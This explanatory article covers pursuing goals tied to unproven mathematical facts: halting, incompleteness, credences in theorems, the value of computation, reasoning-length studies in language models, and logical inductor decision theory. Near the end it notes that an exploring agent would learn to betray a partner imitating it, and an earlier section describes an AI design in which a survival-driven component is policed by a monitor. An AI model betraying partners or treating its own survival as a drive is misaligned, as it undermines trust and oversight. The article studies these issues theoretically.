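# Pursuing goals about undecidable or unproven mathematical facts

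## Mathematical facts an agent can want but cannot check

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to what it wants and what it believes. Textbook agents mostly want things they can check, such as staying dry or buying bread. But an agent can also have a goal that depends on a mathematical fact it has not proved, one its axioms cannot settle, or one instance of a problem that no general method solves. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what an agent can reasonably believe about such a fact, and whether the goal gives it any reason to choose one action over another.

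Suppose a benefactor who knows whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes offers an agent one of three envelopes. The Yes envelope holds $100 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The No envelope holds $100 if the claim is false. The Safe envelope holds $90 either way.

The statement about even numbers is Goldbach's conjecture, which Christian Goldbach put to Leonhard Euler in a letter of 1742. It holds in every case anyone has tried (8 is 3 + 5, and 100 is 3 + 97). In the twentieth century, Chen Jingrun came close to a proof by showing that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of the conjecture in September 2026. In that version, each of the two summands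 needs only an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 qualifies. The article, dated 21 September, treats the original conjecture as still unproved, and the agent with the envelopes has no proof of it either.

### Programs that may never stop

The agent could write a short program that takes 4, 6, 8 and so on in turn, tries every way of writing each number as a sum of two primes, and stops at the first one that has none. The program eventually stops if Goldbach's conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true. So the agent would know which envelope to take if it had a method for telling whether any given program ever stops.

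No such method exists. Alan Turing proved the essential result in 1936, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The textbook version, about whether programs stop, or "halt", came somewhat later. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs for ever". We can then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P does when P receives its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong in either case. The argument assumes nothing about how H works, so it rules out every such program. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute.

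Anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt, but no amount of running can show that a program will run forever. A pattern can also hold for a very long time and then fail. The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, by plusbeauxjours, recounts from papers by Jan Büthe and by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen that the estimate never falls below the true count up to 10^19, but that there is a proof that it does so near 1.4 × 10^316. A program that counted primes one at a time until this happened would halt, but no computer could last long enough to get there. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, which is fallible evidence of the same kind. Number theorists have a better reason for confidence. Their estimates suggest that larger even numbers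 can be split into two primes in more ways, so a very large exception would be very unlikely.

### True, provable, known

Running a program cannot show that it never halts, but a proof sometimes can. Proofs are built in an axiom system, which is a list of starting statements and rules for deriving new statements from old ones, precise enough that a program can check each step. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and a principle of induction. ZFC, a much stronger theory of sets, is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A statement is provable in a system if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps, and refutable if its negation can be.

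Goldbach's conjecture is true if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, whether or not any system proves it or anyone knows it. Provability, by contrast, is relative to a system, and knowledge is relative to a person or community at a particular time.

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, shows that whether a statement is true or provable is separate from whether anyone knows it. Mathematicians had "widely assumed" it for decades, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of some 17 million lines in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*,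 the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it. The proof changed what people knew, not whether the hypothesis was true or provable. People can also be confident that a statement is true without expecting a proof soon. Understanding AI notes that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem, the group of prize problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

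Kurt Gödel showed in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) that truth and provability do not coincide for statements about whole numbers. His first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any axiom system that is consistent (never proves a contradiction), includes some basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. For every such system, there is an arithmetical sentence that the system can neither prove nor refute. Logicians call such a sentence independent of the system.

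This theorem follows quickly from Turing's result, at least for systems that prove nothing false about programs. Suppose such a system proved or refuted every sentence of the form "program P halts on input x". Then a program could solve the halting problem by searching all possible proofs in order of length until it found a proof of the sentence or of its negation. So the system must leave some of these sentences unsettled. In each unsettled case P runs forever, because if it halted, a step-by-step record of the run would serve as a proof. The sentence "P never halts on x" is then true but unprovable in that system.

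For example, Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of the kind just described proves its own consistency statement, the arithmetical sentence stating that the system never proves a contradiction. Equivalently, the sentence states that a program searching the system's proofs for a contradiction never halts. A stronger system may prove this statement. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

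If somebody proved that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic, the agent could take the Yes envelope at once. A counterexample would be a single even number that a finite calculation shows is not the sum of two primes, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any finite calculation. So if Peano arithmetic cannot refute the conjecture, there is no counterexample.

### One question or infinitely many

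Goldbach's conjecture cannot be "undecidable" in the sense that no computer could ever answer it, though people often conclude that it might be.

One program prints "true" and stops, and another prints "false" and stops. Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, so one of these one-line programs prints the correct answer, but nobody can yet prove which.

This follows from the definition of "computable", which requires only that a correct program exist, not that anyone can pick it out. The same argument works for any finite list of yes-or-no questions. Ten questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer sheets, and for each sheet there is a program that prints it. The argument fails only for infinite lists, because a program's text is finite and cannot contain infinitely many answers, so the program has to work them out. An undecidable problem is therefore always an infinite family of yes-or-no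 questions that no single program answers correctly in every instance. The halting problem is one such family. Whether the Goldbach search program halts is a single question in that family, and no single question is undecidable in this sense.

Some of the confusion arises because logicians also call a sentence "undecidable" in a system that neither proves nor refutes it, as in Gödel's title. "Independent" is the safer word for this. Independence does apply to single sentences, but always relative to a given set of axioms. A sentence that is independent of one system is provable in another, such as the system formed by adding that sentence as an axiom.

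Turing's argument shows that no agent running a fixed program can correctly answer every question about whether a program halts. It does not prevent an agent from finding out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. All this assumes that the statement in question has a definite truth value. Few people doubt this for statements about whole numbers, but many doubt it for some statements about infinite sets.

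### Credences in theorems

The agent still has to pick an envelope, and the standard theory of choice under uncertainty gives it a rule. The agent has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each possible outcome o of an action a, and a utility U(o) that measures how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes, and the agent takes the action for which this is greatest. If utility is simply dollars and p is the agent's credence in Goldbach's conjecture, the Yes envelope is worth 100p, the No envelope 100(1 − p) and the Safe envelope 90. At p = 0.98 the values are 98, 2 and 90, so the agent takes Yes. It takes Safe whenever p lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

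Ordinary probability theory may not permit a credence of 0.98 here. It requires that credences are never negative, that a logical truth gets credence 1, and that credences in incompatible sentences add up. If A entails B, then B can be true either with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A). An agent that is certain of its axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved. If Goldbach's conjecture is provable from those axioms, p has to be 1, and if it is refutable, p has to be 0. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

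The usual defence of the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. If the conjecture is provable and the agent, at p = 0.98, sells for 98 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true, the agent is bound to lose two cents. But a bookmaker can be sure of that profit only if he already has the proof. The argument therefore shows that ignorance of logic loses money against better-informed opponents, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the ignorance is irrational.

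An agent that is itself a program cannot meet this demand. Suppose a program C output a credence for every arithmetical sentence, with 1 for each theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 for each refutable sentence. Let E be a program that takes the text of any program P and uses C to compute the credence that P, run on its own text, prints "yes". If this credence is at least one half, E prints "no"; otherwise E prints "yes". When E runs on its own text, it prints an answer after finitely many steps, and Peano arithmetic can prove which answer it prints. Let S be the sentence that E, run on its own text, prints "yes". If E prints "yes", S is a theorem, so C gave it credence 1 and E should have printed "no". If E prints "no", S is refutable, so C gave it credence 0 and E should have printed "yes". Both cases are contradictory, so C cannot exist.

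Real agents have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things they already know. They can reduce it by thinking more, without any new observation. Researchers study what rules should govern credences under logical uncertainty, and one proposal is logical inductors, which assign probabilities to sentences much as a market sets prices.

### Intelligence and any goal whatever

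The agent with the envelopes wants money, and mathematics only determines how much it gets. Whether an agent could want the mathematical fact itself is part of a debate about artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could go with "more or less any final goal", meaning anything an agent wants for its own sake. He was responding to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would turn out to be good.

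Armstrong concedes at the start of *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to prove the Gödel sentence of its own more intelligent successor, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. He then defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal "as long as these goals are of feasible complexity".

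Goldbach's conjecture easily meets Armstrong's proviso, since it takes one line to write down and no time to look up. The proviso limits how hard a goal can be to state and look up, but not how hard it can be to find out whether the goal has been achieved. Yet his supporting arguments depend on finding this out. He reasons that any "measurable" goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that an ideal reward-maximiser would then pursue that goal.

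One of his recipes for building agents with unusual goals joins, in one machine, a clever component that cares above all about its own survival and a simple one that monitors whether the goal is being met and punishes the clever one if it is not. An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, offers by such means an AI with any "easily checkable goal", where the journal version has "easily measurable". On either wording, the recipe does not cover the truth of Goldbach's conjecture, because the simple component could verify a counterexample or a formal proof but not the conjecture's truth directly. The recipe would instead produce an agent that wants a proof, which is a different goal.

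In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the former explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that goal-directed agents "are as tractable as their goals". The weak form of the thesis is that if achieving a goal is tractable, some possible agent pursues that goal. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient in any way, so the only difficulty it faces is the difficulty of the problem.

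The article tests a goal by imagining aliens who pay a fortune for each success. If a person could work out how to earn the money, an agent that wanted the same result for its own sake could do at least as well. Making paperclips passes this test, but two other goals fail. One is to make the SHA512 hash of the state of the universe (the 512-bit output of a standard scrambling function) equal zero as often as possible, which nobody would have any idea how to start doing. The other is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is a contradiction. Armstrong is more willing to allow impossible goals. He says an intelligence could want to disprove modus ponens, the rule that takes "A" and "if A then B" to "B", within classical logic. It would soon see that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which he notes mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

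Now suppose the aliens pay if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Arbital splits the pursuit of a goal into two questions, how much a given policy would achieve and how to find a policy that achieves a lot. Here every policy achieves exactly the same, so there is nothing to search for. The goal is tractable, and is about the easiest optimisation problem there could be, since every policy is a solution. An agent of any intelligence could have this goal, but its intelligence would never help it pursue the goal. Yudkowsky's formula and Armstrong's proviso both allow such a goal.

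### Actionable and hollow goals

Those conditions do not distinguish actionable goals from hollow ones. A goal is actionable for an agent if, by the agent's own credences, one available choice has higher expected fulfilment than another. If U measures fulfilment of the goal, this means that EU(a) > EU(b) for some available choices a and b. A goal is hollow if the agent can state it but EU is the same for every available choice.

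Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.98 to Goldbach's conjecture and can take one of three envelopes. If it wants money, that desire can guide its choice. Wanting the conjecture to be true gives it no reason to prefer any envelope, or any other action, because nothing it does can affect whether the conjecture is true. Wanting to have a proof can guide its actions if it thinks an hour's work would improve its chances of getting one.

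Whether a goal is hollow depends on the agent's credences and options as well as on the goal. If the Safe envelope is removed and p is 0.5, the other two are worth $50 each, and even an agent that wants money has no reason to prefer either, unless it can also think for an hour before choosing. The hash goal is hollow for humans because, as far as anyone can tell, every action open to them leaves the chance of a zero at about one in 2^512. A being that could compute the exact consequences of its actions might be able to act on the goal. Extra intelligence would not help an agent act on the wish that Goldbach's conjecture be true, because its choices make no difference to anything it wants.

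Armstrong's agent that wants to refute modus ponens can act on its goal as long as it gives some credence, however slight, to classical logic being inconsistent and thinks a search might find the contradiction. Once that credence reaches zero, the goal is hollow and gives the agent no reason to act. The goal about the apples is hollow for anyone who has noticed that no number is both even and odd. If a goal contained a less obvious contradiction, an agent might not notice it for years, and until then it would have reasons to act.

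A hollow goal held alongside others need not affect an agent's choices. If the agent's total utility is the sum of a hollow part and the rest, the hollow part adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so it cancels out of every comparison. Nobody could discover such a goal by watching what the agent does.

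## A bet on a distant digit of pi: when to compute before acting

A digit of pi is an easier case than Goldbach's conjecture, because a known program is certain to find the digit, while an hour's work on the conjecture may well produce nothing. The agent only has to decide whether knowing the digit is useful enough to justify computing it.

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard J. Savage considered someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so this person would have to compute it to obey the rules of probability, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox.

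The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He pointed out that the difficulty is the general problem of logical omniscience and is not specific to pi. He proposed tying the rules to knowledge instead of logic, so that an outcome stays possible for a person until they know it is false. Someone who has not calculated the digit can then divide their credence among the ten values without breaking any rule, though they may still do better to calculate first.

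### What a digit costs

Programs that compute pi in decimal normally produce every digit up to the one wanted. With the best methods, the time grows slightly faster than the number of digits, and the storage grows in proportion to it. A laptop finds the first thousand digits in a fraction of a second. In late 2025, the technology site StorageReview announced a record computation of 314 trillion digits.

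In base 16, where each digit stands for four binary digits, a program can skip the earlier digits. Simon Plouffe found the formula that makes this possible in 1995, and he published it with David Bailey and Peter Borwein in 1997:

π = Σ (1/16^k) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)],

where k runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplying pi by 16^n moves the digit in position n + 1 to the place just after the point, so the program needs only the fractional part of the result. The first fraction in each term becomes 4 × 16^(n−k)/(8k + 1). To find its fractional part, the program needs only the remainder when 16^(n−k) is divided by 8k + 1, and it can get this by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder at each stage. Raising 16 to the power 1,000 this way takes 14 multiplications instead of 999, and the numbers never grow large. Once k passes n, the terms shrink so fast that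 a handful of them are enough.

The method needs very little memory, but it still has to work through about n terms to find the nth digit. In 2018 Daisuke Takahashi reported the 100-quadrillionth hexadecimal digit, hundreds of times further out than the decimal record. His result gives no decimal digit, because converting between the bases requires all the earlier digits. Methods for extracting single decimal digits exist, but the time they take grows roughly as the square of n, so an agent betting on a decimal digit will usually have to compute every digit up to it.

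Some digits of pi are too distant for any computer to calculate. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) use the 10^100th binary digit as their example in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They knew of no result on whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in substantially fewer than n steps.

### The value of computation

Suppose an agent wins $10 for correctly guessing one distant decimal digit of pi and nothing for a wrong guess. It assigns each possible digit a probability of one tenth, because pi's digits appear to behave randomly. Any guess therefore has an expected value of $1. If the agent computes the digit first, it is sure to win the $10 but has to pay for the computation. It should compute the digit if that costs less than $9, and otherwise guess.

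The general rule compares the best choice after a computation with the best choice now. For a computation c,

VOC(c) = E[max EU(a | result of c)] − max EU(a) − cost(c),

where VOC is the value of computation, each maximum runs over the available actions a, and E averages over the results that c might have, weighted by the agent's credences. In the pi bet this is 10 − 1 − cost(c).

A computation is valuable only if its result could change what the agent does. Oesterheld and colleagues let their agent choose between the value of the binary digit, which is 0 or 1, and a sure 0.6. Suppose the payoffs are ten times larger, so the agent can take either a sure $6 or a bet that pays $10 if the digit is 1. Without computing, it should take the $6, because the bet is worth only $5 on average. If it knew the digit, it would get $10 half the time and $6 the other half, for an average of $8. So computing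 is worth up to $2. If the sure payment were $9.50, knowing the digit would be worth only 25 cents, and if it were $10, nothing. The value is greatest, at $2.50, when the sure payment is $5 and the agent is indifferent between the two options.

Leaving aside the resources used, the expected value of a computation is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good proved this for free observations in 1967. The argument also applies to computations if the agent's present credences equal the average of the credences it expects to have afterwards.

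Subtracting the cost of computing as a separate item is a simplification. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011), a paper on programs that solve constraint puzzles, notes that this requires certain assumptions about how usefulness depends on time. For the pi bet, it works if the agent pays for computer time and can collect the prize whenever it likes. If the offer expires at noon, a computation that ends at one o'clock is worthless, however little the computer time costs.

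### Treating thoughts as actions

An agent that uses this formula is reasoning about its own reasoning, which researchers call metareasoning. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to the 1960s. Ronald Howard had worked out how to value an observation by how much it improves a decision, and in 1968 James Matheson applied the same idea to computations. That same year, Good independently suggested that a chess program could use it to control its search.

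Good later distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I is ordinary maximisation of expected utility. Type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as Russell and Subramanian quote him in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They also describe an agent that always works out the right answer eventually. A chess program of this sort would choose the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. In Savage's bet, such an agent would compute the digit however long it took, while a Type II agent would first consider whether the computation was worthwhile.

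Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat each possible computation as an action that uses time or other resources and changes only the agent's beliefs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the modern version as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent either runs another computation or stops and acts on its current beliefs. The value of a computation includes the value of any computations that could follow it, assuming the agent chooses them optimally. This is usually too hard to calculate, so programs tend to look only one step ahead.

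### Stopping too soon

Under the one-step rule, which researchers call myopic, the agent evaluates each computation as if it were the last it could do. If no single computation is worth the resources it uses, the agent stops and acts. The rule works for the bet on one digit, as long as the whole calculation counts as one step.

Now suppose the agent gets $10 for correctly guessing whether the sum of two distant digits is even or odd, and it can compute each digit for $1. Without computing, either guess is worth $5. Learning only one digit leaves even and odd equally likely, because the answer still depends on the other digit. Either guess is still worth $5, and the agent has spent $1. Learning both digits guarantees the $10, a net gain of 10 − 5 − 2 = $3. An agent using the one-step rule never starts computing, even though it would pay for the second digit if someone told it the first.

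Looking two steps ahead solves this bet but fails if the bet is on the sum of three digits. In general, looking n steps ahead fails if the bet is on the sum of n + 1 digits. If a step is a single machine instruction, the rule fails even for a bet on one digit, because an unfinished calculation by the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe method doesn't change the agent's credences. An agent that evaluated its instructions one at a time would therefore never do this kind of calculation.

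Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule favours computing, the best possible policy computes too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also show that the best policy stops if the rule would stop now and in every state the agent could reach by further computing. The bet on two digits doesn't meet this condition because the rule would not stop after learning one of them.

The rule can still be good enough in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) conceded that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general" but used it in an Othello program that examined possible moves in order of the estimated value of examining them. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta, the standard search method, while looking at significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same formula.

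Hay and colleagues propose a less short-sighted rule, which they call blinkered. For each option, the agent considers any number of further computations about that option, but none about the others. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure $6 and a ticket that pays $10 if the sum of the two digits is even, and each digit costs 50 cents to compute. Without computing, the ticket is worth $5 on average, so the agent would take the $6. Learning both digits raises the average payoff to $8 for $1, a net gain of $1. The agent misses this gain under the one-step rule but finds it under the blinkered rule, which lets it consider both computations together because both concern the ticket.

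A simulation compared the rules on 1,000 choices among 25 options whose chances of success were unknown, with a fee for each random trial of an option. The blinkered rule did significantly better than all the others tested. The one-step rule stopped improving as the fee fell, because it soon reached a point where no single trial could change its choice.

Hay and colleagues also tested a stopping rule based on the value of computation in the game of Go. The standard method at the time, UCT, chose which moves to simulate as if each simulation were a bet with real losses, and it had no natural stopping point. They modified a strong Go program to estimate the value of simulations at the first move of each search and to save unused ones for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move on a 9 × 9 board, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original.

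The value of a computation can depend on options that the computation is not about. In another of their examples, option A is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal chances, option B is worth 1.75 or 0.25 with equal chances, and finding out either option's value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent does best to look at A first if a third option has a known value of 0, but at B first if that known value is 1. So the agent cannot choose the order of its computations by giving each one a fixed score.

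### How long deliberation can last

Hay and colleagues show that, under the best policy, the expected number of computing steps is at most the value of knowing everything relevant divided by c, the cost of each step. In the bet on one decimal digit, knowing the digit is worth $9, so if each step costs one cent, the best policy takes at most 900 steps on average.

A particular run can last much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal chances. The agent can pay a small fee to simulate the uncertain option. Only the difference between successes and failures matters, and if the fee is low enough, the best policy is to continue until one is ahead by two. After two simulations, the probability that successes and failures are tied, leaving the agent where it began, is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The paper gives 1/3,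 but the argument does not depend on the figure. The chance that the agent is still undecided after twenty simulations is (4/9)^10, about 3 in 10,000.

An unlucky agent may therefore pay more in total fees than the decision was ever worth, yet be right to pay each one. It cannot recover the fees it has already paid, and whenever the tally is level, another simulation is worth exactly what it was worth at the start. Each time, there is some chance that the agent will continue, but the chance that it continues forever is zero.

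### Deciding how long to decide

Choosing a computation also takes computing. To apply the formula, the agent has to estimate the computation's cost and gain. It could ask whether that estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. Savage may have had this sort of regress in mind when he wondered about paradox.

For the bet on one digit, the regress is harmless, because the estimate is a single subtraction. Harder choices can require much more computation. Suppose the prize is 1 unit and each trial reduces the payoff by 0.001. Hay and colleagues' bound allows at most 247 trials of an option when the alternative has a known value. To plan for them with the blinkered rule, a program has to consider about 31,000 possible tallies of successes and failures. Hay and colleagues repeat this for 129 possible values of the alternative, which makes some four million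 cases before the first trial. Such planning makes sense when each trial uses a lot of resources or the decision is very important. Russell and Subramanian think that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

One reply is that the estimate can be rough. In *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, Tolpin and Shimony (2010) studied an agent that has to choose which measurements to make before it acts. Their method uses crude estimates of each measurement's value where these are good enough, rather than calculating the exact value every time. In their tests, this significantly reduced computing and only slightly reduced the quality of the final decisions. Their result shortens the second level of reasoning, but it does not show that an agent should stop there.

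Russell and Subramanian propose judging the whole program. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, in the environments it will face, as any other program that could run on the same machine. The time the program spends thinking, and thinking about thinking, counts towards its score. Whether it should have deliberated more is not a separate question, because programs that deliberate more are among those it is compared with. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a group of equivalent ones, must do best.

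For a stream of pi bets, the best program could be very simple. Suppose each billion digits costs a dollar of computer time and the positions vary widely from bet to bet. The program computes the digit if its position is below nine billion, and otherwise guesses 7. The designer works out the threshold once, so the program only has to compare two numbers to decide whether to compute.

The same standard gives an absurd answer for a single bet on a known position. Ten one-line programs each print a different digit, and one of them wins the $10 with almost no computation. That program is bounded-optimal, but the agent can pick it only by computing the digit or getting lucky. So bounded optimality runs into Savage's difficulty again unless the program has to handle more different bets than it could store answers for.

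Even then, we may be unable to find the best program. There are 2^8192 possible one-kilobyte programs, a number with 2,467 digits, which is too many to test. Russell and Subramanian find bounded-optimal programs only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail sorter. They also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a constant-factor difference in speed.

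The weaker standard helps when the agent does not know its deadline. The agent can run a procedure with a budget of one second, then two, then four, and so on, keeping the answer from the latest finished run. When the deadline arrives, that run will have had more than a quarter of the total time. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no theory could determine the best way to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They require only that an agent facing repeated bets learn to choose well in the long run.

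### Language models that choose how long to reason

A reasoning language model writes out its working before it answers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) takes computer time, so the model faces a version of the stopping problem. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and colleagues applied the value of computation to this problem. They rewarded a model for how much its written reasoning raised its probability of answering correctly, minus a penalty for length. Across three models, this cut the number of tokens by 20% to 37% compared with two common ways of eliciting reasoning, with about the same performance on the tasks.

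In *AdaptThink* (2025), Jiajie Zhang, Nianyi Lin and colleagues trained models to decide at the outset whether to reason in writing. Training gave a fixed bonus for answering directly, so a model learned to skip the working on problems where doing so reduced accuracy by less than the bonus. On three sets of mathematics problems, the training shortened the responses of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by 53% on average and raised its accuracy by 2.4%. The bonus corresponds to the cost in the formula, but the researchers set its size, not the models.

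Other evidence suggests that models sometimes stop reasoning too soon. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked questions. When the model tried to stop reasoning, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait" to keep it going. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two correct answers out of 30.

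## Choosing actions on a logical inductor's credences

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical inductors as a way to set credences in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor gives sentences of arithmetic prices between 0 and 1 every day. Programs called traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true, while a theorem prover gradually works out what follows from the axioms. The prices have to be such that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. An agent can use the prices as its credences in the expected-utility rule. This works well for the bet on a distant digit of pi, because the digit doesn't depend on what the agent chooses.

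Some sentences of arithmetic describe what programs do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a logical inductor's prices for such sentences as a way for an agent to have graded confidence about an unfamiliar program's next move before any proof is available. But the agent is a program too, so arithmetic sentences about its own next action also have prices. Its choice then depends on the prices of sentences that the choice itself will make true or false.

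### Five dollars or ten

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows how this can go wrong in an easy choice. Every day the agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. It uses the logical inductor's credences to calculate its expected utility conditional on each action, and picks the action with the higher value. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the agent keeps taking the $5, even though it should obviously take the $10.

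In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional bets to hold two estimates in place: the agent gets $5 if it takes the 5, and nothing if it takes the 10. The agent therefore takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on the first estimate, which is accurate, and its bets on the second are void because the agent did not take the 10. It still has its money the next day and does the same again.

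Traders can build such a conditional bet out of ordinary ones. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the 10" costs 20 cents, a share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10" costs 4 cents, and each pays $1 if its sentence is true. The trader sells five of the second for 20 cents and uses the money to buy one of the first. If the agent takes the 10 and gets $10, the trader loses $4. If the agent takes the 5, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

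Better-informed traders cannot profit from the mistake, because their bets about taking the 10 are void too, so the prices still meet the definition of a logical inductor. The agent's goal is actionable, since its credences rank one choice above the other, but the ranking is wrong and the agent never takes the 10, which would correct it. Garrabrant's argument shows only that some inductors behave this way. One commenter on his post defended such worst-case reasoning by arguing that the market's dynamics are hard to analyse precisely.

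The same mistake can arise without any prices. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so if the agent takes the 5, the sentence "if it takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets nothing". Suppose the agent searches for a proof of S and takes the 5 if it finds one. If S has a proof, the agent takes the 5, which makes both halves of S true. The agent's axioms can prove that if S is provable then S is true. By Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, a system that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence, so a proof of S exists, and the agent finds it and takes the 5. Researchers call such misleading conditionals spurious counterfactuals.

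A commenter on Garrabrant's post replied that an inductor solves the example if its prices obey the probability rules for "and", "or" and "not" and every sentence already proved has price 1. It is easy to prove that if the agent takes the 10, it gets $10, so the sentence "the agent takes the 10 and does not get $10" has price 0. As long as the price of taking the 10 is above zero, the expected utility of taking it is then $10, and no trader has enough money to change that. The commenter added that the example was only an illustration. People want to use logical inductors where the agent can't prove such implications and has to generalise from experience about what each action would bring.

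### Trying each action now and then

Another commenter suggested adding wealthy traders who bet that each action has at least a small chance of happening. This would not help, because the trader with the false estimate loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

So Garrabrant considers an agent that sometimes does take the 5. Before choosing, the agent looks up the prices of "I take the 5" and "I take the 10". If either price is below a small number ε, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility. The price of an action cannot stay below ε, because the agent would then keep taking the action and traders would profit by buying shares in it. Traders cannot reliably predict when the agent will explore, since it does the opposite of a confident prediction. Exploration therefore looks random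 to them, and the agent gathers evidence about both actions. In the long run it takes the 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

With ε at 1%, this costs the agent about five cents a day. Exploration is much more dangerous when one of the options would be disastrous. An agent that faces 100 such decisions and tries the disastrous option 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of trying it at least once.

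If the agent reduces ε over time, it must still explore infinitely often on every easily computed set of days. Exploring on day n with probability 1/n fails this condition, even though the agent explores infinitely often overall. On days 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, the expected total number of explorations is about 0.8. A rich trader could keep its false estimate in place on those days alone and probably never lose much by it. The agent can meet the condition while exploring on an ever smaller share of days.

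Exploration also fails against a predictor that cannot tell when the agent is exploring. Suppose the agent gets the amount it takes plus $100 times the inductor's price for "the agent takes the 5". This resembles Newcomb's problem, published by Robert Nozick in 1969, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a small extra sum. If the agent takes the 5 on 99% of days, it gets about $104 on those days. When it explores, the price is still 0.99, so it gets about $109 for taking the 10. If it usually takes the 10, it gets about $11, and only about $6 when it explores the 5. In both cases the agent observes that the 10 pays $5 more, so it learns to take the 10 and earns about $11 a day instead of $104.

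The large reward came from the link between the action and the prediction, and exploration breaks that link. Garrabrant notes that such an agent would also learn to betray a partner of similar power who was trying to imitate it.

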